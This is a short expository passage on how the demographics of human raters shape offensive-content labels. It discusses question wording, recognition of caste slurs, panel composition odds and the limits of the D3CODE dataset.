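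It would help to ask raters both whether the comment insults a group and whether they object to the subject itself. The wording of such questions matters, because some of the disagreement between groups depends on whether raters are asked for their own view. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful others would find an image, instead of how harmful they found it themselves, the chance that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater fell from 57% to 53%.

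Raters outside the targeted caste may not recognise a caste insult. A Canadian rater probably wouldn't know a slur for a lower caste, and a higher-caste rater in Delhi might know it but consider it an ordinary word. If the targeted caste made up 5% of the people a client could hire, a random panel of five would have no members of that caste about 77% of the time, and they would be a majority on about one panel in 900.

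A rule against caste insults would give a rater in Delhi a reason to flag a word that the rater considers ordinary. The client would still need people from the targeted caste to help write the guideline, since they are the most likely to know which words to include. D3CODE did not analyse caste, so its 444 Indian raters can't show whether the people insulted by a comment about caste agreed with the Indian majority label.
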